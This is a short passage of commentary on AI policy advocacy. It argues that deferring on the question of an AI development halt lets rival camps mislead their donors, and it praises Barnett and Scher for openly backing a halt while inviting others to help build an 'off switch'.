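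Deferral does worst on honesty, because it lets each camp tell its supporters a different story. A halt advocate can tell donors that the testing office is the first step towards a ban, while an accelerationist can tell other donors that it will make a ban unnecessary. Both may be sincere, but at least one group of donors is paying for something it won't get. Barnett and Scher avoid this problem. They say openly that they want a halt, and they invite people who don't want one to help build the off switch. They may lose some allies this way, but those who stay know what they are helping to build.
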